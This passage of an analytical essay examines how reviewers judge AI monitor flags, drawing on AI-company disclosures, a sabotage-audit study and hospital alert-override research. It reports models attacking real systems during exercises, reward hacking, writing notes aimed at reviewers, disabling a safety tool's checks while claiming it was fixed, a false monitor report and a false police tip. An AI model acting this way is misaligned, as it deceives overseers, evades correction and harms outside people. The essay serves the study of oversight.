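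That is one full transcript for every 500 flags. But reading all 10,000 flags at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, a week's work for 21 people. By April the company was reading the 50 or so transcripts a week mentioned earlier, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's next report, also gives about 50 for August.

Searching the 481 million transcripts by hand would have been even less feasible. At the same pace, reviewing the 9.2 million that Anthropic passed to Claude would have taken almost 400 person-years.

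Software dismisses most weak flags before anyone sees them, and its designers build their own expectations into it. Anthropic would have liked to see the two mass deletions of computing jobs mentioned earlier, but it thinks they probably never reached a researcher because the second stage concentrated on actions that could lead to a major disaster.

Anthropic has tested the monitor more thoroughly than the steps that follow it. In February, the monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, 98% to 100% of the attacks in two smaller collections, and all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include an attack. Anthropic had not tested the classifier that removes false positives, or the pipeline from start to finish.

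Anthropic researchers reported in April that they had spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand to check the automatic scoring of training runs and behavioural tests. They picked a substantial minority of those transcripts by random sampling, text searches and other methods that ignored the scores, and they did not find many important problems that the scoring had missed. This suggests that low scores were usually correct in those settings, but the same may not be true of agents' everyday work.

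### Low caution at the approval prompt

According to Anthropic, users' review of Claude Code's commands is weak, likely because almost none of the commands turn out to be malicious, so users aren't very cautious. Most users also let the tool edit code and run simple commands without asking, though employees often skim or read what it produces.

The company is guessing at the reason, and the 97% approval rate mentioned earlier can't confirm its guess. If 99% of commands are fine, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of all commands. To detect carelessness, the company would need to know how often users approve bad commands.

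Low caution could have two different causes. Users who have seen hundreds of harmless commands may have learned that harm is rare, and Bayes' rule supports lowering the prior for that reason. They may also be worn out from answering so many prompts and have stopped reading them, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Showing fewer prompts should help with fatigue, but it would do little for users who have learned that harm is rare, unless a larger share of the remaining prompts were justified.

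The same report contains weak evidence that trust in a particular model matters. Anthropic's employees are especially inclined to report problems during the first few days of using a new model. This may be because they don't trust it yet and so look harder, because a new model does more surprising things, or because they think reports are more useful early on. Anthropic put only modest effort into checking how reliable employees' reports are, and is not confident that they cover every important kind of problem.

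### Which oddities staff investigate

When Anthropic staff discover strange behaviour, they post it on the company's internal Slack and decide how much effort to spend on it. The company is more likely to assign many people to a major problem, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the task. It is less likely to investigate failures that are rarer and have no clear path to catastrophe.

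The size of the possible loss should affect the choice, but rarity is harder to interpret. A failure that happens once a year does less total harm than an equally bad one that happens every day. But once staff have confirmed an odd event, its rarity doesn't show that it was benign, and a model that misbehaves deliberately might do so rarely. A transcript with a modest score often contains a single odd event that wouldn't obviously lead to disaster, so this policy would tend to put it near the bottom of the list.

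Anthropic has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. It expects them to catch blatant misbehaviour but says they may miss subtler forms without conclusive evidence. A case that scores 0.2 probably lacks such evidence.

After a successful investigation, Anthropic expects staff to reverse the harmful action, look for and reverse similar ones, and change the security controls, the monitor or the training as needed. For some kinds of sabotage, the company argues that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because it would then search for the others. If so, missing a bad case also means missing the related cases that a search would have found, so a flag is worth opening even when it is less likely to be a real case.

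In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. Staff went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the tasks that had taught it these habits.

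In the other episode, mentioned earlier, reviewers wrongly dismissed flags on training environments, the tasks and reward rules that models learn from. By spring the company was making environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each flagged one. In April it froze all changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put them back only after fixing them.

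A prior of one in ten is a hundred times the 0.1% base rate in the earlier example. At that prior, even a flag with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the chance of a real problem to 69%, so "probably a false positive" is a bad default. The reviewers may have had better reasons in individual cases, and Anthropic doesn't report how many flags they dismissed. Anthropic suspects that imperfections in its quality control may have contributed to the security incidents it disclosed that summer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should make reviewers more willing to act. It is also working with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise, which should give reviewers better evidence.

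### Numbers the companies don't publish

As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. It also objects that Anthropic reports how often monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a person after the later filters.

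The probability that a company catches an attack is a product of three probabilities:

P(caught) = P(flagged) × P(reaches a reviewer, given a flag) × P(escalated, given a review)

In a small Anthropic test, four of five planted transcripts reached human reviewers. This suggests that about 80% of attacks would reach a reviewer, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. Outsiders don't know what share of those attacks reviewers would escalate. If 80% reach reviewers, the system catches 76% of attacks when reviewers escalate 95% of those they see, and 32% when they escalate 40%.

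GovAI also asks companies to report what share of model outputs they monitor and how long they take to detect an attack. It says the synthetic attacks should resemble real ones. Otherwise the escalation rate could be misleading, because a reviewer who spots every crude imitation may still dismiss a realistic attack.

### Taking an agent's word for it

In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its own staff at first read transcripts too generously. On July 30 the company reported three cases in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of the simulation, and they had regularly written this in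 their reasoning.

By September 9, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. The company regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

In the second investigation, staff did more than read the transcript. They restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in it after changing the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff also showed each tool result, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real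 system than the model had been during the incident.

A reviewer of an ordinary flag faces the same problem when the agent has explained its action. Suppose 95% of honestly mistaken agents write that they are in a simulation, and 80% of rationalising agents write the same. That statement should then raise the odds of an honest mistake by a factor of only about 1.2. If the agent that changed the deployment script wrote "this permission is required for the repair", the reviewer would learn more by checking whether the repair works without the permission.

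In another of these incidents, an internal research model appeared to behave better. It eventually identified its targets as real and immediately stopped its attack. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the runs. Someone who read only the original transcript would have trusted the model too much.

These were serious incidents that many people studied for weeks, so they don't directly test how reviewers treat low scores. But each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work by the model, and a reviewer with a few minutes has much less information.

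Anthropic later disclosed milder behaviour, more like the permission change. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the summer's incidents.

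Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted the tip on July 18, when it was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police department's notification email went to spam, and that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on September 28.

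The 72-day gap is an example of the detection delay that GovAI wants companies to report. The length of the delay doesn't show its cause. A monitor may have missed the transcript, a flag may have sat unread, or a reviewer may have dismissed one, and each would need a different remedy. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar lists questions about the July incidents that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. A colleague's warning, like a low suspicion score, is a weak signal, and somebody has to decide whether to follow it up.

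### Two hours to judge five models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model would expose one that was openly sabotaging its work. They prepared three saboteurs and two benign models. An automated auditing agent ran the models through simulated tasks and produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and written reports. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, served as the human reviewer and had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

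Bowman correctly identified all five models as saboteurs or benign, giving each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company and each benign model a less than 50% chance. Bowman would have tried hard to block broad deployment of the saboteurs.

The automated agent on its own exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. For the other two, its overall report left out the incriminating examples, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. The scores of individual transcripts almost always reflected the sabotage, but the averages did not show it, possibly because all five models often misbehaved erratically. For example, if a model had 400 transcripts that each scored 2 out of 10, changing five of those scores to 9 would raise the average by less than 0.1. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including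 those that scored high for bizarre behaviour. In one of these, a model asked to repair a crashing safety tool disabled the tool's checks and said the tool was fixed.

Bowman also had to weigh weaker evidence against one of the benign models, which had given a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Bowman looked for further clear examples of sabotage, couldn't substantiate any, and kept the estimate above zero but below 50%. Treutlein and colleagues say staff would have followed up such red flags in a real audit. A 40% suspicion of a benign model counts as a correct answer in this game, but it would be alarming if a company were about to release the model.

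The evidence needed to reach 97% depends on the auditor's prior, and a game in which three of five models are saboteurs justifies a far higher prior than real life does. If Bowman began by giving each model a 60% chance of being a saboteur, a likelihood ratio of about 22 would have been enough. In the earlier table, evidence of about that strength raised a prior of 1 in 10,000 to only 0.2%. What Bowman knew about the number of saboteurs also matters, because someone guessing at random would get all five models right one time in 32, but one time in ten if they knew there were exactly three.

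The evidence was probably much stronger than a ratio of 22. Some transcripts explicitly stated a plan to sabotage Anthropic, which would justify alarm even if sabotage had seemed very unlikely beforehand. The auditor's success with those cases is therefore weak evidence of how the same person would treat an ambiguous permission change, especially in a queue where almost everything is innocent. Bowman also knew that the task in the game was to find saboteurs and had good reason to keep looking.

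The study also included only two benign models, so the absence of false accusations is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Treutlein and colleagues point out that all the saboteurs were overt, and that the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the benign models had behaved as well as released ones, the average scores alone would have exposed every saboteur, and the human reading would have added less.

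Other exercises at the company had mixed results. In one, Anthropic reports, a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four models that staff had deliberately misaligned. It also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four comparison models, so reviewers had to judge how bad the behaviour was to tell the two groups apart. A later audit failed to detect a misaligned model whose harmful behaviour didn't occur in the situations the audit covered.

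### Simulated reviewers and 125 actions

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studied a smaller decision: whether to let a coding agent carry out a single action or ask a person first. Turan collected 125 actions, most deliberately difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The difficult actions included ambiguous ones, such as installing a software package, and harmless ones that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages.

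Three "reviewers" then labelled the same actions. They were not people. A language model played all three, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers' kappa was 0.52, which is usually called moderate agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For example, reviewers whose labels matched 70% of the time, when chance alone would produce 37.5% agreement, would have a kappa of 0.52.

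Much of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. In signal detection terms, the two seem to have had different response criteria, though they may also have differed in discriminability. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well (kappa 0.71), but the pragmatic one agreed less with each of them (0.42 and 0.47). A model told to be cautious will label fewer actions safe than one told to be pragmatic, so the instructions produced some of the disagreement, and real reviewers might agree more or less.

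Turan also tested an automated guard that gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. To let no dangerous action through, the guard had to send nearly every safe one to a person as well. Turan assigned a penalty of 50 for allowing an action that should be blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for a needless escalation. With these values, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

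That conclusion depends heavily on the share of dangerous actions, which was two thirds in the test set. If one in 1,000 live actions needed blocking and the rest were safe, allowing everything would incur an average penalty of 0.05 per action, compared with 1 for escalating everything. A company that copied the threshold from the test set would overwhelm its reviewers for very little gain.

The paper's title refers to a simulation of reviewer fatigue. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the probability of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. With ℓ for the number of reviews so far:

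r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would therefore be catching 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan used this curve to calculate how many dangerous actions would get through at different escalation rates.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
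|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three rows, escalating everything is less safe than escalating about two thirds or three quarters of actions. The guard lets dangerous actions through when it escalates too little, but escalating too much tires the reviewer, who then lets them through instead. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed curve and leaves a study of real reviewers to future work. The guard's scores come from tests, but nobody measured the two-point decline, the 20% floor or the capacities in people.

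The simulated reviewer also tires at the same rate whether every alert is justified or none is. Anthropic, by contrast, attributes low user caution to users rarely finding anything wrong. Two thirds of Turan's actions are dangerous, so a real person reviewing them would be constantly reminded to pay attention. Someone who reads 50 transcripts a week and finds nothing might lose interest long before reaching the most they could review.

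### Separating the score from the trust

None of these studies showed reviewers the same transcript with different scores while also varying how much reason they had to trust the agent. Bowman saw scores, but nobody altered them to test whether the judgements would change. The companies' disclosures don't list reviewers' decisions by score.

An experiment could vary both the score and the agent's track record. Researchers could give engineers the deployment-script session with a score of 0.05, 0.2 or 0.6, and tell some of them that the agent had completed 10,000 sessions without a confirmed problem and others that the company had deployed it that morning. They would need to record how probable the engineers thought misconduct was, as well as their decisions, because engineers who trusted the agent might dismiss the case at both 0.05 and 0.2 whether or not they had used the score. Only those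 who had used it would give a higher probability at 0.2.

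## Hospital records of overridden alerts

AI companies publish little about how their reviewers handle flags, but hospitals have recorded how doctors respond to automated warnings since at least 2000. Most of the records come from prescribing software, which compares each new order with the allergies, test results and other drugs in the patient's file. If a doctor orders an antibiotic for someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin, an alert may warn that the combination can cause bleeding. The doctor can accept the alert by changing or cancelling the order so that the warning no longer applies, or override it by leaving the order unchanged. Many systems then ask for a reason for the override, which the doctor picks from a list or types in. The software logs the alert, the response and the reason, so researchers can count them later.

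Prescribing alerts resemble Claude Code's approval prompts more than a queue of flagged transcripts. They interrupt an action before it happens, and the prescriber whose order triggered the alert is also the one who judges it. The prescriber may be reluctant to admit a mistake, but usually has far more information about the patient than the software does. The alerts rarely include a probability, although some hospitals sort them into tiers by severity.

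### Four overrides in five alerts

Doctors override most of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of alerts about pairs of drugs that may be harmful together and found an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the pooled rate does not reliably predict the rate at any one hospital. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies covering many kinds of alert and found a similar range, from 46.2% to 96.2%.

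As with Claude Code's approval prompts, a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the alerts may be false. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examines the medical records behind 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often override. Only 28 of the alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant, which is close to the 8% positive predictive value in the earlier monitoring example. The researchers chose these drugs because they expected the alerts to be less relevant, so the hospital's other alerts may be relevant more often.

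The sample also included 182 alerts that doctors had not overridden. Only 28 alerts in the whole sample were relevant, so doctors went along with at least 154 irrelevant alerts. Studies that examine only overrides can't detect this kind of error.

### Judging the overrides

Researchers usually check whether overrides were wrong by having pharmacists or doctors read the patient's chart and compare the decision with published guidelines. In the largest such study in the review by Poly and colleagues, Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts to prescribers treating outpatients. The prescribers overrode 82,889 of them, or 52.6%. Assessors judged about 53% of the overrides in a sample of 600 to be appropriate. If the sample was representative, prescribers wrongly overrode about a quarter of all the alerts.

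That average hides large differences between types of alert.

| What the alert concerned | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, yet nearly all the allergy overrides were appropriate and most of the kidney overrides were not. If an AI company disclosed only that its reviewers dismiss 78% of flags, outsiders could not tell whether most of those dismissals were appropriate. The overall figure could also look acceptable while reviewers wrongly dismissed nearly every flag of one kind, such as those for permission changes.

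The judgements of appropriateness are uncertain. Assessors within a study agreed closely, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97, far above the 0.52 for the simulated reviewers described earlier. But they had worked out their criteria together, and criteria differ between studies. In one 2016 study of intensive care, assessors judged none of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate, while assessors in another judged 82% appropriate. The difference seems too large to come from the doctors' decisions alone.

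Harm to patients would be a better test of whether an override was wrong than assessors' opinions, but few researchers have measured it. Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at adverse drug events (injuries caused by medication). The review lists an increase in these events due to inappropriate overrides in all five. So some overrides that assessors call wrong seem to hurt patients, even where most alerts are false.

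### Knowing the patient

According to Poly and colleagues, the two most common reasons for an override are that the doctor will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. In the second case, the doctor judges an alert about patients in general using a prior based on this patient's history.

How much that memory should count depends on the danger the alert warns about. Suppose that one in ten patients with a recorded penicillin allergy is truly allergic, and that a true allergy causes a reaction in half of all courses. After three courses without a reaction, the probability of a true allergy falls from 10% to 1.4%, and the doctor has good grounds to override. Now suppose that a pair of drugs causes a dangerous bleed once in every 1,000 courses, no matter who takes it. Three courses without a bleed are almost certain whether or not the combination is dangerous,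 so the doctor learns almost nothing from them. This may be part of why assessors approved of so many allergy overrides and so few overrides of drug-interaction alerts.

An agent's clean record has the same limits. If a hijacked agent would misuse its access in half of its sessions, a handful of clean sessions is good evidence that nobody has hijacked it. But a handful of sessions would almost certainly be clean even if the agent had a fault that appears once in 1,000 sessions.

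Other doctors override an alert because they think withholding the drug would be worse than the risk of giving it. A doctor who selects "no reasonable alternatives" or says that the benefit exceeds the risk may agree entirely with the alert's estimate of the danger, but has a higher threshold for acting on it. Doctors also log corrections to the facts behind an alert, such as that the patient isn't pregnant, the medication list is out of date, or the allergy record is wrong. These corrections are new evidence, like the engineer's confirmation that someone approved the permission change.

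A doctor who overrides an alert with the reason "will monitor" neither accepts the alert nor dismisses the danger, but promises to do what the theory section called investigating. Assessors often count this reason as appropriate. However, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that a doctor who promises to order a test or reduce a dose must still do so after the override, and the software may not help. Some reasons left the matter to another member of staff, although other users often can't see the reason. Similarly, if a reviewer closes a flag with the note "check with the infrastructure team", that team may never see it.

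The lists of reasons are also a poor way to record what doctors think. Wright and colleagues found 177 distinct reasons at ten clinical sites, according to a summary of the study on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. Some reasons were irrelevant to drug interactions. A busy doctor may pick whichever entry closes the window fastest, so a logged reason such as "patient tolerated before" may not be why the doctor overrode the alert.

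Doctors say in interviews that they value their own knowledge of the case. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025) brings together nine studies of general practitioners' views. The doctors saw reminders as a way to keep care safe, but some worried about their accuracy and feared that computer recommendations would take precedence over experience and context. Some also doubted themselves after ignoring a reminder, which suggests that people who override an alert aren't always confident that it's wrong.

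### Too much work or too many repeats

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two common explanations of why people stop responding to alerts. One is overload, in which people have too much to process and can't pick out the alerts that matter. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert as they get used to it.

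Between 2010 and mid-2013, 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

Seeing more patients or having more appointments made no detectable difference to how many alerts clinicians accepted. But acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per appointment, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were such repeats.

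Ancker and colleagues tracked six newly introduced reminders and did not find that clinicians became desensitised to them. Only one, for flu vaccination, drew a strong early response that later declined, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and clinicians who already received thousands of reminders a year may have become used to reminders before the study began.

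These results compare clinicians with one another, so they don't show that a particular clinician would accept more reminders after receiving fewer. Clinicians with many reminders per appointment may have had patients with more complicated illnesses, for whom standard advice was less suitable. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per appointment accepted more of their reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients was responsible.

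The results for repeated alerts are more relevant to a monitoring queue. If a clinician had overridden a reminder the first time, the chance of overriding it the next time was 87.9%, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Clinicians overrode more than 99% of all drug alerts, so the reminders are better evidence that the first decision tends to influence later ones.

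This consistency can be sensible, because the same alert for the same patient usually contains no new evidence. A doctor who was right to override it once is probably right to override it again. But if the first decision was wrong, repeated alerts do little to correct it. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a misbehaving agent each time a monitor flags it, and each decision is independent, the reviewer will catch it within three flags 87.5% of the time. If the first chance is still 50% but each dismissal makes the next one 87.9% likely, as with the reminders, that falls to 61%. The argument that a misaligned model will give itself away again therefore depends on whether the same reviewer sees the second flag, and on whether it looks like the first.

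### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

Hospitals also use graded risk scores, which resemble a monitor's suspicion score more than prescribing alerts do. Many are for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, and a model that calculates each patient's risk every few minutes could in principle warn staff before they notice the condition themselves.

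Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluations, including one that Wong and other colleagues published in 2021, found the model badly calibrated and poor at separating patients with sepsis from those without it. Evaluators usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the Epic model in outside evaluations.

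The result depends partly on when the evaluators stop counting predictions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.62 when predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness are included, and 0.47 when they are excluded. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, d′ falls from about 0.4 to about −0.1, so the model had no useful ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it before clinicians recognised the illness.

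According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the sepsis model's scores seemed to reflect patients' tests and treatments. Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect an infection, and the order can raise the score. Before doctors ordered a culture, the model gave higher scores to only 53% of the patients who got sepsis.

If a sepsis score reflects the doctor's own orders, a doctor who treats it as a second opinion counts the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor might put the probability of sepsis at 20%, order a culture, and then see an alert that appears to have a likelihood ratio of 5. Multiplying the odds by 5 raises the probability to 56%. But if the alert only reflects the order, the probability is still 20%. A monitor could mislead a reviewer in the same way if the transcript includes an engineer's complaint about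 the agent and the reviewer has already heard the complaint from the engineer.

A low score can be falsely reassuring. Some early-warning algorithms may give a patient a low risk score simply because nobody ordered the tests they rely on. A reviewer who sees a suspicion score of 0.05 would similarly want to know whether the monitor rated the agent's commands as harmless or the commands were missing from the transcript.

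Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on data from its own past patients. At each system they found the score, out of 100, at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Patients above that score who had sepsis | Median lead over clinicians, for cases caught |
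|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

With these thresholds, a patient who scored 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but at none of the other three. Based on the published sensitivity and false positive rates, an alert had a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 at Michigan and about 15 at MetroHealth. MetroHealth's alerts were more often true than Michigan's, even though sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth. Staff who changed hospitals would have to relearn what a score of 20 meant. Reviewers at AI companies might also have to relearn what scores meant if they changed companies or if their company changed its monitor.

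The chance that an alert is true also depends on the period it covers. Between 13% and 26% of alerts were for patients who developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 2% to 4% were for patients who developed it within four hours. A doctor who examines the patient right away and finds nothing wrong may mistake an early alert for a false one.

The second model seems to give some warning. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order that suggested a clinician suspected sepsis, its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. However, the median lead of 1.4 to 7.1 hours covers only the sepsis patients it flagged, and in Oregon about a quarter of those had essentially no lead. Doctors may also suspect sepsis for some time before they order anything.

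A sepsis warning can come before the official onset and still give an attentive doctor no new information. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis that many models are trained to predict. The second Epic model's median lead over that same definition was 1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth. The patients were different, though, and sepsis is easier to spot in a written case than on a crowded ward.

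At five hospitals that used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) for sepsis, a physician or other senior clinician evaluated 89% of alerts over two years, although only 2.1% of the patients screened had sepsis. This is a much better response than New York clinicians gave to drug alerts, but the figures measure different things. A clinician evaluates an alert by looking at it and recording a judgement, which may be that the patient is fine. Many reviewers of AI agents might also evaluate most of their flags, since reading them is their job.

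Use of TREWS coincided with treatment that started 1.85 hours earlier. Researchers also reported fewer deaths among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody had confirmed in that time. Critics who had data on more than 650,000 patient visits elsewhere replied that this comparison was probably severely biased, because it ignored other differences in the two groups' care. A doctor who already suspects sepsis is likely to confirm the alert quickly, and is also likely to treat the patient quickly with or without the alert.

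### Screeners who saw past a wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how people respond when a risk score is wrong. Workers on the county's hotline for child abuse and neglect decide whether to "screen in" each report, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records, for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the software labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to override the label.

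For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

Workers used the score. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but afterward they chose more of the high-scoring cases and fewer of the low-scoring ones. They also often overrode the mandatory label, screening out 34% of all cases that carried it and 43% of those that carried it by mistake. So they were more likely to override the label when it was wrong, but they still followed most of the mistaken labels.

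The results for scores that were too low are more encouraging, and more relevant to the problem of a modest suspicion score. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Investigations supported their choices. More than half of the underestimated cases they screened in led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

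"True score" here means the score the model would have calculated from the correct data, which could still be wrong about the child. Workers could have produced this pattern without noticing any errors, by giving the displayed score little weight and judging the case for themselves. This is consistent with another result, that workers screened in cases that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Yet the rate for such cases had risen from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced. If the label had caused that rise, cases that lost it through the fault should have been screened in less often, unless there were too few of them for the difference to show.

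De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still open the records behind the score, which still held the correct information. The workers had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. A reviewer who sees only a monitor's summary can't check the underlying transcript, and one who has only ever reviewed flagged transcripts hasn't learned to judge cases without a monitor.

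The call workers had another advantage over reviewers of AI agents because every report reached a person, whatever its score. Workers screened in about 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores. A monitor's lowest-scoring transcripts don't reach the queue, so nobody can disagree with their scores. Cases that deserve action are also far more common at a child-abuse hotline than in a coding agent's traffic, and a worker who screens in nearly half of all reports has no reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

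### Beliefs and outcomes missing from the logs

A log entry records what someone did about an alert, but not how probable they thought harm was. Two doctors may override the same warning about warfarin for different reasons. One is convinced that the danger is negligible, while the other thinks the chance of a bleed is one in ten and plans a blood test for the morning. If both select "will monitor", their entries are identical. The log also doesn't record what either doctor believed before the alert appeared, so researchers can't calculate whether the alert changed their minds too much or too little.

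Interviews give more direct evidence of what clinicians believe than override records do. For example, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with clinicians who use a machine-learning system for sepsis. But someone who explains a decision weeks later may reconstruct a belief to fit the decision.

Most of the research also lacks data on patient outcomes. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed them. A patient who has a bleed after going home may go to another hospital, and the prescriber who overrode the alert may never hear of it.

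The sepsis studies have a less obvious version of this gap. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose alert was dismissed and who was never treated could not count as a sepsis case, so the alert would count as a false alarm and the dismissal as correct. An AI company would introduce the same bias if it defined real misconduct as whatever its reviewers had escalated. By that definition, its reviewers would never miss anything, and its monitor would look less accurate each time they wrongly dismissed a flag.

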